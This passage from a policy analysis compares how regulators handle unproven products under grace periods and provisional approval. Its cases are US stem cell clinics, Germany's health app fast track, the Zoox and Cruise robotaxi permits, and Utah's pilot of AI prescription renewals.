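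The first census had found a similar mix. Of the 351 businesses in 2016, more than 300 advertised treatments for orthopaedic conditions and 80 for neurological ones, according to Medical Xpress (2016).

These totals somewhat overstate unsanctioned use, because a clinic can sell an unproven treatment legally. The FDA has mostly regarded lightly processed bone marrow as exempt when doctors use it for orthopaedic conditions, and bone marrow was the most common product. A count of advertisements also doesn't measure how many patients each clinic treated.

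### Who came forward

The FDA has not disclosed how many clinics sought approval during the grace period. Wilson Bryan, who directed its cell therapy office, told an industry conference in June 2021 that the agency was "very disappointed" by the number. He also said that month that very few firms had taken the necessary steps (RAPS, 2021). By September 2021, no clinic had won approval for a stem cell product. A few got permission to run trials of COVID-19 treatments, but Knoepfler suspects that the FDA had relaxed its requirements too far during the pandemic.

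The designation attracted companies other than these clinics. Marks cited it in 2019 as a clear success of the framework, with 97 requests and 33 designations by April of that year. But FDA's *Cumulative CBER Regenerative Medicine Advanced Therapy (RMAT) Designation Requests Received* (2025) shows requests falling from 47 in fiscal year 2018 to 24 in fiscal 2021, which suggests that clinics were not joining in large numbers. Requests later recovered, and by September 2025 the FDA had granted 193 of 388. Drug and biotechnology companies made all 14 designated products approved by then, which are listed in FDA's *CBER Regenerative Medicine Advanced Therapy (RMAT) Approvals* (2025) and include gene therapies for sickle cell disease and cell therapies for blood cancers. These companies would almost certainly have sought approval anyway. The designation may have helped them, but it did little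 to reduce unsanctioned use.

### What happened to patients

The Pew Charitable Trusts, a US research and policy organisation, collected 360 reported injuries from stem cell and similar procedures between 2004 and 2020. Its report, *Harms Linked to Unapproved Stem Cell Interventions* (2021), describes life-threatening infections, chronic pain and deaths. Some patients of US Stem Cell, a Florida company, suffered severe vision loss after clinic staff injected cells from fat into their eyes.

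Only five of the 360 reports came from the FDA's own injury database. Drug makers and hospitals must report complications to the agency, but individual doctors need not, and patients often do not know where to report them, so the true number is probably higher. Some of the injuries came from other treatments, such as concentrated platelets from the patient's blood, which the tissue rules do not cover. Pew's total also spans 17 years, and there is no reliable count of patients to compare it with, so it cannot show whether treatment became more dangerous during the grace period.

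In a trial, the clinics would have had to record their patients' results and report serious side effects. Because they stayed out, the FDA learned about injuries mostly from journalists, medical journals and lawsuits.

### Did the grace period cause the growth?

Turner told the Associated Press that the policy "backfired", and argues that many businesses probably realized the FDA would act against few of them and used the time to start selling. Company announcements support part of this account, showing that many clinics opened or added stem cells to their services during these years.

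But the clinics were multiplying long before 2017. *Regenerative medicine therapies*, a review article, puts their number at two in 2008 and almost 600 in 2016. There is also no comparison group, because the policy covered the whole country at once. As a rough check, we can extend the growth between the first two censuses, which was about 26% in 13 months. At that rate there would have been about 1,650 clinics in March 2021, and Turner found 1,100 more than that. Some of the difference must come from better searching, as Turner acknowledges, and a trend drawn from two points is weak evidence. The fastest growth came after 2019, when some clinics were also advertising treatments for COVID-19.

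If the FDA's grace period had been the main thing attracting new clinics, growth should have slowed in June 2021, after it ended. Turner found that most businesses were still selling and that more were entering the market. This evidence covers only a few months, but it suggests that clinics paid little attention to the FDA's formal policy and a good deal to how rarely the agency took anyone to court.

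The cost of the official route could also explain the low take-up. Marc Scheineson, a former FDA lawyer, told the Associated Press that nobody was adopting it because it required a million dollars' worth of toxicology and animal studies just to show that a treatment was safe for human use. Lawyers for the clinics have an interest in stressing the cost, but the claim is plausible given the kinds of businesses involved. Only 23% of those in Turner's 2021 census presented themselves mainly as stem cell or regenerative medicine clinics. The others included chiropractors, podiatrists, spas and dental clinics, which offered stem cells as one service among many. Few of them could have run a drug trial, and a trial might have shown that the treatment did not work.

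The episode therefore provides little evidence about a route such businesses could realistically have used, such as registering, reporting injuries and treating a limited number of patients in a supervised study. Registration might have attracted more clinics, but it would also have let them advertise a link with the FDA while selling unproven treatments, which the agency had good reason to avoid.

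### Letters, lawsuits and new state laws

The FDA disputes that it stood aside. Marks said in 2020 that the policy "was never intended to provide a cover for bad actors", as RAPS reported. During the grace period the agency issued 14 warning letters and 24 less formal "untitled" letters, and wrote to about 400 other businesses to say it had noticed their advertising. It also sued US Stem Cell and the Californian clinics. Laertis Ikonomou, a stem cell researcher, said clinics thought they could keep selling until the FDA got serious and then take down their websites.

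The courts have mostly supported the FDA. A federal appeals court upheld its authority over a similar business in 2014. In June 2019 a judge ruled that the FDA could stop US Stem Cell's fat procedure, and another appeals court affirmed the decision in 2021, just as the grace period ended. In California, however, the trial judge sided with the clinics, and an appeals court did not reverse that ruling until September 2024. The appeals court held that the mixture was a drug and did not qualify for the single-operation exception, because the clinics had removed fat and put back something substantially different.

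The Supreme Court declined to hear the clinics' appeal on 14 October 2025, which left the FDA's victory in place but did not decide the legal question for the whole country. The case went back to the trial judge, who still had to choose a remedy. The case was already pending in June 2019, so it took more than six years to settle whether one group of clinics was selling a drug.

Some states have passed laws permitting treatments that the FDA has not approved. The Niche's *Another state challenges FDA on biologics* (2024) describes a 2023 law in Nevada and a later one in Utah that allows placental stem cells. Florida followed on 1 July 2025, allowing doctors to market and give unapproved stem cell therapies for orthopaedic conditions, wounds and pain (Werner and Klock, *New Florida Law Attempts to Provide Leeway for Certain Stem Cell Treatments*, 2025). In March 2026, Wyoming became the fourth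 state to do so, according to *'Right to Try' Laws Place Stem Cells Front and Center* (2026). Its bill covered certain cells from the patient's own body.

These laws cannot override federal requirements, so a clinic that follows them may still face FDA enforcement. But the laws give clinics a legal argument and make enforcement politically harder. Federal policy has also become less predictable. Marks was forced out in 2025, and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, has accused the FDA of suppressing stem cells.

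The agency still acts against individual sellers. Its inspectors visited two linked companies in Arizona in late 2025 and found them selling unapproved umbilical cord products. FDA's warning letter, *R3 Medical Companies* (2026), is dated 14 August 2026, eight months after the inspection and more than five years after the grace period ended. In October 2026, North Dakota's attorney general warned residents about companies promoting unfounded stem cell treatments at free dinners (Erickson, 2026, *ND Attorney General warns of companies offering unfounded stem cell treatments*).

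### When a deadline carries little risk

If Scheineson's figure is right, early safety studies alone would have cost a clinic that chose to comply in 2018 as much as it earned from 250 treatments at the median advertised price. A clinic that ignored the FDA would probably have received nothing worse than a letter. Even if all 38 warning and untitled letters had gone to businesses in Turner's 2021 census, fewer than 3% would have received one. Waiting was cheaper, and the deadline did not change that because few clinics expected a penalty when it passed.

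A grace period without credible enforcement therefore mostly gives unsanctioned operators more time to sell. It may also attract new ones, though the censuses cannot show how many. In terms of the break-even test, the clinics' grace period drew in almost no deployments and may have added many.

The FDA would not have needed to act against every clinic. Canadian cryptocurrency platforms accepted supervision partly because they faced a clear legal risk without it, and the AIDS-era buyers' clubs stopped selling faulty ddC when the FDA asked. The agency could have limited the grace period to clinics that were already open and registered by a set date. New entrants would then have had no protection, and the FDA would have had a list of clinics to start with on 1 June 2021.

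## Germany's fast track for health apps

In Germany, a manufacturer that fails to prove in time that its health app helps patients loses its income from health insurers, whereas most stem cell clinics faced no consequences when the FDA's deadline passed. Since 2020, German doctors have been able to prescribe listed apps, paid for by the statutory insurers that cover most of the population. The apps treat conditions such as depression, back pain and obesity, usually over 90 days. Germany was the first country to pay for apps in this way, according to *Germany changes rules for digital health applications* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington.

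### How an app gets onto the list

The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM) keeps the directory of apps that insurers must pay for. To be listed, an app needs a CE mark, which shows that it meets European rules for medical devices and allows the manufacturer to sell it. Listing determines whether insurers must pay for the app, not whether it can be sold, so there are few unauthorized apps for the fast track to bring into compliance.

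The original 2020 wording of *§ 139e Verzeichnis für digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen; Verordnungsermächtigung*, published by Gesetze im Internet, sets out the procedure. The manufacturer must show that the app is safe, works properly, meets quality standards and protects personal data with up-to-date security. It must also prove a "positive healthcare effect", either a medical benefit or an improvement in how patients receive and manage their care.

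The agency must decide within three months of receiving a complete application, though in justified cases it can take up to three months more, according to Service Bremen, an official information portal. Unlike drug approval, the procedure has no "clock-stop" to let a manufacturer pause the review while it fills a gap. BfArM (2021) reported that most manufacturers who withdrew their applications said they needed more time to prepare. Germany's health ministry, the Bundesministerium für Gesundheit, has counted more than 200 manufacturers that applied after May 2020, far more than the number of apps that reached the directory.

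Manufacturers must prove that an app is safe and protects data before it is listed. A manufacturer that cannot yet show a benefit may apply for a provisional listing of up to 12 months. It must give a plausible reason to expect a benefit and submit an evaluation plan written by an independent institution. If the agency approves the application, it specifies the evidence that the manufacturer must deliver, and the directory marks the app as being on trial. Manufacturers of apps in the higher-risk device class IIb cannot use this option and must prove benefit before listing.

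When the trial ends, the agency has three months to assess the evidence. It can list the app permanently, or extend the trial by up to 12 months if the results so far show that later proof is more likely than not. Otherwise it must remove the app. The manufacturer can reapply only after a year and with new evidence, and the app cannot get a second provisional listing.

### What happened to the first 74 apps

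The best figures come from GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the national association of statutory insurers, which reports to parliament every year. Between September 2020 and the end of 2025, 74 apps entered the directory:

| Status at the end of 2025 | Apps |
|---|---|
| Permanent from the start | 14 |
| Provisional at first, then permanent | 34 |
| Provisional and still on trial | 10 |
| Provisional at first, then removed | 16 |

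Most manufacturers therefore entered before they had proof. The agency had decided 50 of the 60 provisional cases, confirming 34 apps and removing 16, about a third of those decided. One in five of the confirmed apps kept only part of its original scope. Seven of the removals came in 2025, the most in any year, and only six new apps joined that year. By October 2026 the directory had grown to 62 apps, 50 of them permanent, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen* (2026).

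The extension has become normal, although the law presents it as an exception. Trials have lasted 20 months on average. Of the 34 confirmed apps, only four had a final decision within 12 months, and 17 took 24 months or more. The agency's review accounts for some of the extra time, but manufacturers clearly found it hard to recruit patients, run a study and report results in a year.

Under the break-even test, most of the 34 confirmed apps are probably diverted deployments, which reached patients sooner than they would have if manufacturers had needed proof first. The 16 removed apps are mostly added deployments. An ineffective app is less likely than an ineffective drug to injure a patient, but it can delay a treatment that works.

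### A listing that ends unless the evidence arrives

A provisional listing in Germany has a set end date from the start. By contrast, an American drug keeps its accelerated approval after a failed trial until the FDA withdraws it, which took four years for Makena. In Germany, the app's manufacturer must provide the evidence, and an unclear result counts against it. To get more time, the manufacturer must convince the agency that it is likely to produce the proof later, and it normally gets only one more year.

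The law also removes most of the agency's discretion. If BfArM finds the evidence insufficient and considers later proof unlikely, it does not have to weigh patients' attachment to the app or the lack of alternatives.

The end date is still not fully automatic, since the agency has to judge the evidence and the manufacturer can go to court. The migraine app sinCephalea entered the directory on trial in October 2022. BfArM removed it 24 months later because it saw no proof of benefit, but a social court then issued an urgent order that required BfArM to list the app again. Insurers paid €690 per prescription throughout. The app left the directory only on 22 January 2026, after a higher court's decision and almost a year after the manufacturer had entered insolvency proceedings.

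Expiry by default shifts the burden of proof, but it needs support from the courts. If a judge can restore a listing while the case continues, the company has the same reason to prolong the dispute as the maker of a failed drug. Suspending payment during the case, or holding the money in a separate account, would remove much of that reason.

### How good the evidence is

The agency's guide requires quantitative studies with a comparison group. According to BVMed (2026), the medical technology industry's association, manufacturers must also conduct the studies in Germany, enter them in a public register and work with an independent scientific institute. They may use real-world data, meaning data from ordinary care.

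Trials with a comparison group still have limits. Patients know whether they are using an app, so researchers cannot easily provide a convincing placebo. The main outcome for depression or tinnitus is usually how patients say they feel, and they may report feeling better because they expect the app to help. A trial against a waiting list can show that an app is better than waiting, but not that it works as well as a therapist.

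The patients who use an app in practice may also differ from those in its trial. GKV-Spitzenverband cites analyses by two large insurers, Barmer and Techniker Krankenkasse, which found that a significant share of users had a different condition from the one the app treats, had a medical reason not to use it, or had not yet received a firm diagnosis. Doctors do not have to state a diagnosis on the prescription, so nobody knows how common these cases are across all apps.

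### Paying before proof

The manufacturer sets its own price for the first 12 months. A negotiated price applies from the thirteenth month, but negotiations cannot finish while an app is on trial. Insurers usually keep paying the manufacturer's price until the negotiations finish, and the manufacturer then has to repay the difference. If the agency removes the app, the price from the thirteenth month is normally zero, so the manufacturer must repay everything it received after the first year.

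By the end of 2025 the insurers had spent €401 million on the apps, €171 million of it in 2025. For the 40 apps with a negotiated or arbitrated price, the average price fell 59%, from €552 to €227. The price of the most expensive app, levidex, fell from €2,077 to €248, although the first price was for a single unlimited licence and the second is for 90 days.

The insurers describe the system as a subsidy for industry. They calculate that they paid €56 million more in the apps' first years than they would have at the average negotiated price, and they cannot reclaim the difference. They advanced another €63 million in second years, which manufacturers are supposed to repay, but nine manufacturers had filed for insolvency by the end of 2025. The insurers consider more than €25 million in claims for removed apps to be at risk. GKV-Spitzenverband wants negotiated prices from the first day and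 an end to provisional listing. In August 2026, another insurers' body, AOK-Bundesverband, also called for stricter proof of benefit and an end to unregulated prices (*Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen*, 2026).

The two proposals should be judged separately, because provisional listing accounts for less than half of the overpayment. The 14 apps that proved their benefit at entry started at an average of €564, slightly more than the apps that the agency confirmed later, and negotiations cut both groups' prices by similar amounts. If Germany abolished provisional listing but kept free pricing, proven apps would still cost more than twice the negotiated rate for a year. The first-year payments for the 16 removed apps came to about €7.5 million, less than 2% of total spending, which is a modest price for finding out that 34 others met the agency's standard.

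Manufacturers reply that they need income while they gather evidence. They have to pay for a comparative study in Germany before they know whether they will have a product. Few doctors prescribed the apps at first, and patients had activated apps only 65,000 times across all products by the end of 2021. The insurers' own figures support the manufacturers. Eight of the 16 removed apps earned less than €300,000 in their first year, which would cover little of the cost of a clinical trial and running a company. BVMed's *Stellungnahme zum DiGA-Bericht des GKV-Spitzenverbandes 2025* (2026) objects that costs are a poor measure on their own, because the apps form part of a wider course of treatment. Pharma Deutschland's *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen (DiGA) stärken statt ausbremsen* (2026) calls for reliable payment and less bureaucracy.

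Slow uptake is no longer a general problem. Patients activated 695,000 apps in 2025, 63% more than the year before. One obesity app, Oviva Direkt, accounted for 44% of them. The insurers attribute much of its growth to advertising and to "prescription services". Patients using these services fill in a short questionnaire and then have a video appointment with a doctor, who certifies that they need the app. The insurers also report that some manufacturers advertised "clinically confirmed" effectiveness while their apps were still on trial. Patients could mistake a limited official decision for an endorsement, a risk Payactiv's customers also faced.

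### AI and software updates

The insurers' statistics group apps by disease rather than technology, so they do not show how many use AI. Until an app has a negotiated price, the pricing rules cap what insurers pay for it if it is widely used, but they exempt apps whose main function relies on AI. Manufacturers therefore have a financial reason to present a product as AI before anyone has shown that the AI improves it.

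Since February 2026, an application must also state whether the app complies with the EU's AI Act, where that law applies. Covington notes that, according to the government's explanation of the rule, the manufacturer only has to say whether the act applies, because an app with a CE mark is already presumed to be safe and to work. The fast track therefore adds little scrutiny of the AI itself. It tests whether the whole app helps patients, which is probably more useful for a doctor to know.

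Updates are harder, because the evidence describes the version patients used in the trial. The law requires manufacturers to report significant changes to a listed app without delay. The agency then has three months to decide whether to amend the listing or remove the app. If it learns of an unreported change, it can set a reporting deadline, usually of no more than four weeks, and threaten a penalty of up to €100,000. It can remove the app if the manufacturer still does not report the change.

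A new ordinance, the *Zweite Verordnung zur Änderung der Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen-Verordnung* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), defines "significant change" more precisely. The term includes any change that materially affects safety, data protection or the proof of benefit, and any change in the patient group. Manufacturers can report small editorial corrections to the directory entry in a simple notice up to four times a year.

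This solves part of the problem that ended Upstart's no-action letter, because the agency has a fixed time to respond and minor corrections do not need a full review. But the manufacturer decides first whether a change is significant. The 2020 wording also covers changes that the manufacturer has already made, so an update could reach patients before the agency has ruled on it. An app whose AI model changes every few weeks could change several times within the three months.

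### Monitoring after permanent listing

Until 2026, manufacturers were largely free of the duty to produce evidence once an app had a permanent listing. From July 2026, the new ordinance requires them to keep collecting data on permanently listed apps. They must report how long and how often patients use the app and how many stop early. For a 90-day app, a patient counts as having stopped after three weeks without use. The first reports are due by 15 April 2027.

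Patients' own reports on their health and satisfaction follow a year later. From 2028 manufacturers must also use disease-specific questionnaires at the start and end of treatment. BfArM will publish the main results once an app has usage data for at least 200 patients in a quarter. The agency must also publish its reasons for removing an app, which should help doctors whose patients were using it.

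Since January 2026 the law has required at least 20% of an app's price to depend on performance. The first monitoring data will arrive more than a year later, so insurers and manufacturers have had little to base the payments on. Both opposed the scheme as bureaucracy that would teach them nothing new. Their criticism is partly right, since answering the questionnaires is voluntary and there is no comparison group. Patients with back pain often improve without treatment, and a questionnaire cannot distinguish that improvement from the effect of an app. Figures on early dropout are more useful, because an app that most patients abandon in the first weeks is unlikely to help them.

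Lawmakers want to act on those figures quickly. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Digitalverband warnt vor neuen DiGA-Abschlägen* (2026) reports a planned amendment that, from January 2027, would cut an app's price by the percentage of users who stop using it within 28 days. The manufacturers' association SVDGV objects that some patients stop because they reach their goal early or go into hospital. It also points out that discounts for high sales and performance-based pay will take effect only in 2027, so nobody yet knows whether they work.

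## Driverless cars: the Zoox exemption and the suspended Cruise permit

Unlike a German health app, which must be on an official list before insurers will pay for it, an American carmaker's new model can go on sale without prior approval. The carmaker certifies that the car meets federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looks for faults afterwards through investigations and recalls. Only a car that does not meet the standards needs the agency's permission, called an exemption.

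NHTSA wrote its safety standards for cars with human drivers, so they require equipment such as brake pedals and mirrors, but none yet covers the software that drives a car. A company that adds such software to an ordinary car can therefore certify the car as usual. If the company removes the steering wheel, it has to ask for an exemption, and NHTSA can then set conditions on how the car drives.

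### Zoox's disputed certification

Zoox, which Amazon owns, makes a robotaxi with inward-facing seats and no manual controls. In July 2022 it announced that it had certified the car as meeting every federal standard. Other companies with unusual vehicles had applied for exemptions instead, and NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing record of its investigation, calls Zoox an outlier. Zoox told the agency that it had intended from the beginning to design a car that complied.

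NHTSA demanded the basis for the certification in September 2022 and opened a formal investigation of 64 cars in March 2023. Its staff inspected two of them and in December 2024 reported several apparent violations of the standards. Some of the cars had meanwhile been running on public roads. Zoox applied for an exemption in June 2025. NHTSA granted it 60 days later, on 4 August, and closed the investigation the same day.

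The exemption came from a programme for research and demonstrations, which NHTSA had previously used for imported vehicles. Between 2016 and 2024 it exempted 347 of them, according to its letter to Zoox (NHTSA, 2025). In 2025 it opened the programme to American-built cars, and Zoox was the first to benefit. The letter sets 28 conditions, including these:

- Zoox could not charge fares. It could run no more than 50 cars at a time until it had filed a full month of reports and discussed them with NHTSA.
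- The cars had to stay within named areas and speed limits, such as 25 mph in San Francisco, and off the road in heavy rain, dense fog or strong wind.
- A trained remote assistant had to be on duty whenever the cars were running, ready to make any of them stop.
- Zoox had to report crashes and injuries within one business day, and traffic citations or cars stuck in a lane for more than two minutes within five.
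- Every month it had to report each car's mileage, along with events such as hard braking, lost connections and unplanned shutdowns of the driving system.

Zoox also had to cover or remove any statement that the cars met all federal standards. It could install new software that kept at least the same level of function but needed permission to change the cars' capabilities or routes, and NHTSA asked for at least 45 days to respond. This is more practical than the arrangement that led Upstart to leave, because Zoox could make routine updates without review. The exemption lasted one year, and NHTSA could revoke it at any time.

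Under the break-even test, these cars are the clearest drawn-in deployments so far. They were already on the road, the government disputed their legal status, and the exemption brought them under conditions that an ordinary certified car does not face. The mileage reports were especially useful because they let NHTSA compare the number of incidents with the distance driven.

Zoox faced few consequences for deploying its cars before it had an exemption. NHTSA closed the case because Zoox now had one, without a final ruling on whether the company's certification had been valid, and the closing record mentions no fine. Another company could conclude that it can deploy first and apply later with little legal risk. A legal fight might have taken years, as it did with the Californian stem cell clinics, so the settlement may have been the quickest way to get the cars under supervision. But NHTSA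 knew where the cars were and who owned them, so it did not have the usual excuse for not enforcing the rules, that nobody can find the offenders.

### From free rides to paid ones

Eighteen days after the first exemption, Zoox applied for a second one that would let it charge passengers. The second application fell under a different section of the law, which requires the exempted car to be at least as safe overall as one that complies. The process was slower and more open. In March 2026 NHTSA invited comments for 30 days through the Federal Register (2026), but the public could see only redacted versions of Zoox's application and its answers to the agency's questions.

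NHTSA approved the application in late July 2026, 11 months after Zoox filed it. The exemption covers parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, windscreen wipers and rear visibility, and runs until 31 July 2028 (NHTSA, 2026). Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 cars in each of the two years. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, told Reuters that the car's systems performed better than a compliant vehicle's, but that the agency still wanted to make sure the driving software would "operate appropriately" (Carrier Management, 2026).

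Some of the evidence on the driving software will therefore arrive after approval. NHTSA has dealt with this by controlling how Zoox can expand. Under its *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption*, the agency will issue "Operational Authorizations", which it can widen as the technology matures. Accelerated drug approval puts no such limit on sales. Zoox must also report crashes and inappropriate stops, and publish maps of where its cars operate.

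Critics doubted that Zoox had earned the exemption. Peter Kurdock of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety said "there really was no data behind the promises", according to the Associated Press' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). TTD, a federation of transport unions, wanted NHTSA to reject the petition or at least require its approval before any change to the cars' operating conditions. NHTSA saw material that the critics could not, including nearly a year of monthly reports, so outsiders cannot tell from the public record whether its judgement was sound. Publishing the incident and mileage figures would have helped them assess it.

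Zoox's safety record before the decision was mixed. In March 2025 it recalled 258 vehicles after two motorcyclists were injured in collisions with Zoox vehicles that braked unexpectedly, according to Reuters' *NHTSA closes probe into 258 Zoox vehicles*. In July 2026, the month of the approval, it recalled its fleet of 105 vehicles because the software might not detect heavy smoke. Morrison had just told the whole industry to stop its cars from obstructing police and firefighters.

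The argument that the exemption improves compliance applies only to the original cars, at most 64 of them. The new exemption allows up to 5,000 cars, and nearly all will be additional deployments, so the case for them depends on how safely they drive and how useful they are. Zoox still needs state approval, and Smart Cities Dive reports that the company was working with regulators in Nevada and California on the requirements for paid rides.

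In June 2026 NHTSA proposed a rule to allow robotaxis without brake pedals, and it is rewriting other standards that assume a driver. NHTSA expects that, once it finishes, individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary". Without the need for exemptions, companies would avoid a slow process over parts such as wipers, which a driverless car may not need, but the conditions on Zoox would lose their legal basis. NHTSA has started work on the first federal standards for driving software, which Morrison expects by the end of the Trump administration. If the hardware rules change first, companies could certify cars like Zoox's themselves, with no federal check on the driving beforehand. Tesla is already producing its Cybercab, which has no human controls, but has not explained how it will get approval.

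### California's staged permits

California requires permission before a driverless car carries the public, whether or not it has a steering wheel. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides which cars may use the roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission decides which companies may carry passengers.

| Permit | What it allows | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| DMV testing | Tests on public roads | A safety driver in the car |
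| DMV driverless testing | Tests with nobody at the wheel | A plan for dealing with police and firefighters; reports of collisions |
| DMV deployment | Use by the public | Vehicles that the DMV considers safe for the public; accurate safety information |
| Commission pilot | Free rides | A DMV testing permit; no shared rides |
| Commission deployment | Paid rides | A DMV deployment permit and a carrier's permit; for driverless rides, a passenger safety plan |

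The stages let a company earn more freedom as it gains experience. By the summer of 2023 Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, could offer free driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, but could charge for rides only in part of the city and only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. In December 2022 it had asked for permission to charge throughout the city at any hour. The commission approved the request on 10 August 2023, in its *Resolution Approving Authorization for Cruise LLC's Expanded Service* (2023).

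San Francisco's transport agencies had objected. The city had used 911 calls to count 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars in seven months of 2022, most by Cruise. Cruise cars had blocked buses, obstructed a fire engine and run over a fire hose. The city wanted smaller steps and public data, because much of what companies gave the commission was released only in redacted form.

Commission staff decided that the objection was not a valid protest because it relied on policy arguments and would reopen earlier decisions. They assessed whether Cruise's application was complete and whether its plan to protect passengers was reasonable. Cruise argued that the DMV was responsible for the cars' technical performance and the city for traffic violations. Each agency had a defined job, but the city's evidence about the risk to other road users did not fit easily into the process for approving the expansion.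 After a Cruise car and a fire truck collided, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, according to InsideEVs.

### The collision and what Cruise disclosed

At about 9.30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman on a San Francisco crossing and fled. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but ran her over before stopping. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over instead of staying stopped, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

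By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and later published its findings. The firm concluded that staff meant to show officials the full video and let it "speak for itself". Staff did not mention the dragging aloud, and poor internet connections probably prevented officials in three meetings from seeing the video properly.

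| Regulator | What it first learned from Cruise | When Cruise gave a full account |
|---|---|---|
| DMV | Video on 3 October that, as officials saw it, ended at the first stop | Full video on 13 October |
| Utilities commission | Phone call on 3 October that described only an immediate stop | Full video on 19 October |
| NHTSA | Video call and written report on 3 October, neither of which described the dragging | Full video on 3 October, but no written account until 3 November |

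The law firm found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead officials in the meetings, but Cruise paid for that review. The written reports are harder to excuse. Federal rules require a description of what happened after a crash, and according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise left the dragging out of both its one-day and ten-day reports.

The DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the collision and 11 days after receiving the full video. Cruise then stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide, and in November it recalled all 950 of its cars, according to Chapman (2024) of the Associated Press.

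The fines came later and were small:

- The utilities commission imposed its maximum of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld information (Carrier Management, 2024).
- NHTSA collected $1.5 million in September 2024 and required regular reports for two years.
- Cruise paid a further $500,000 to settle a criminal charge. In the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, prosecutors agreed to hold off for three years if it kept to the terms.

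These penalties total about $2.1 million, so losing the permits threatened the company much more. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Why the suspension was quick

The DMV took 22 days to suspend Cruise's permit, whereas the FDA took four years to remove Makena after its confirmatory trial failed. The main difference was legal. California's rules require the DMV to suspend a testing permit immediately when public safety demands it. Under the suspension order (California DMV, 2023), Cruise could request a hearing, but the request would not pause the suspension. Cruise then had to show that it had fixed the problem, whereas Makena's maker kept selling the drug while it contested the removal.

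The facts also made the decision easier. One company owned and controlled every car, so it could take them all off the road at once. The harm was visible on video, and California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists two separate faults among the grounds for suspension, the car's behaviour and Cruise's failure to disclose it. Passengers had other ways to travel, so there was no equivalent of the patients who pleaded for Makena. The suspension left Cruise its permit to test with a safety driver, which gave the DMV an option between doing nothing and closing the company down.

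The DMV could suspend Cruise's permit this quickly because of a single shocking crash. If the cars had been slightly worse than human drivers but had no such crash, the DMV would have needed statistics to justify a suspension.

### Relying on the operator

The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and had to ask Cruise for the rest of the video, which the car's own cameras had recorded. If Cruise had given no agency the full footage, officials might have taken much longer to learn what happened. Genevieve Shiroma, a commissioner, and Robert Mason, an administrative law judge at the commission, wrote in their *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) that an omission can break the commission's rules even if the company did not intend to mislead. This standard is sensible for a system that depends so heavily on self-reporting,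 because a regulator can seldom prove intent.

Cruise's October report was incomplete, and so were four earlier crash reports that it amended after a review. All four were about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. NHTSA's settlement then required Cruise to report its mileage by area, its software updates and its known traffic violations every 90 days. Regulators need this information from every operator, but here NHTSA obtained it as part of a penalty.

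The conditions on Zoox go further from the outset. Zoox must supply video of the entire event after any crash or injury, along with any police reports it receives. It still writes its own incident reports, so NHTSA needs outside sources to check them. San Francisco's count of 911 calls is one such source. Cities, police and fire departments see many incidents that a company might describe differently or not have to report.

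### States with fewer permits

Cruise also ran driverless cars in Texas and Arizona, neither of which had a staged permit system like California's in 2023. It voluntarily stopped its driverless operations in both states after the suspension in California. Texas and Arizona therefore benefited from California's permit system, but that system might not protect them from a company that does no business in California.

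Nobody can tell from current data whether California's permits made its roads safer. Most companies do not report how many miles their driverless cars cover, so nobody can calculate a crash rate, as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety pointed out in 2026. Companies also report many minor incidents that human drivers would ignore, so a simple count makes driverless cars look worse than it should. The institute has found that Waymo's driverless cars crash less than human drivers, according to a headline in Carrier Management, but one company's good record does not show which state's rules work better. A fair comparison would need the same company's crashes per mile in both kinds of state, on similar roads and with the same software.

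## Utah's pilots of AI that renews prescriptions

Utah negotiates a separate agreement with each company whose AI product conflicts with a state rule, whereas California puts every driverless car company through the same series of permits. Utah's best-known agreement lets Doctronic, a health technology start-up, use AI to renew prescriptions, a decision that the law otherwise leaves to licensed professionals. Doctors check every renewal at first and fewer later if the results are good.

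### How Utah's agreements work

In 2024, Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which negotiates these agreements. The office can relax a state rule for one company and one product for up to 12 months, then grant up to two one-year extensions, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The agency that enforces the rule, which for medicine is usually the Division of Professional Licensing, must also sign the agreement. The office can end an agreement at any time for any reason. It reports its findings each year to lawmakers, who can decide whether to change the rule for everyone.

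Doctronic signed its agreement in October 2025. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the division will not act against the company for practising without a licence, or against the doctors whose names appear on the AI's prescriptions, as long as Doctronic follows the terms. All other state and federal laws still apply, and an injured patient can still sue. Doctronic must send the office a monthly report on how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how often doctors agreed, and any complaints or harm it learns of.

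The agreement also bars Doctronic from mentioning the arrangement in advertising without permission, which guards against the trouble that Payactiv caused the CFPB. The state was less careful with its own publicity, titling its launch announcement *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* even though the agreement is explicitly not an endorsement.

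Doctronic had little evidence about renewals when it applied. Its main study compared its AI with doctors in 500 urgent-care telehealth consultations. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. But urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, whereas a renewal depends on whether a long-term drug still suits the patient. Most of the relevant evidence therefore had to come from the pilot.

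### What the AI may renew

Doctronic already offered a free AI chat service and $39 video visits with doctors. An AI renewal costs $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a blog post about the pilot. The process has several steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old prescription label.
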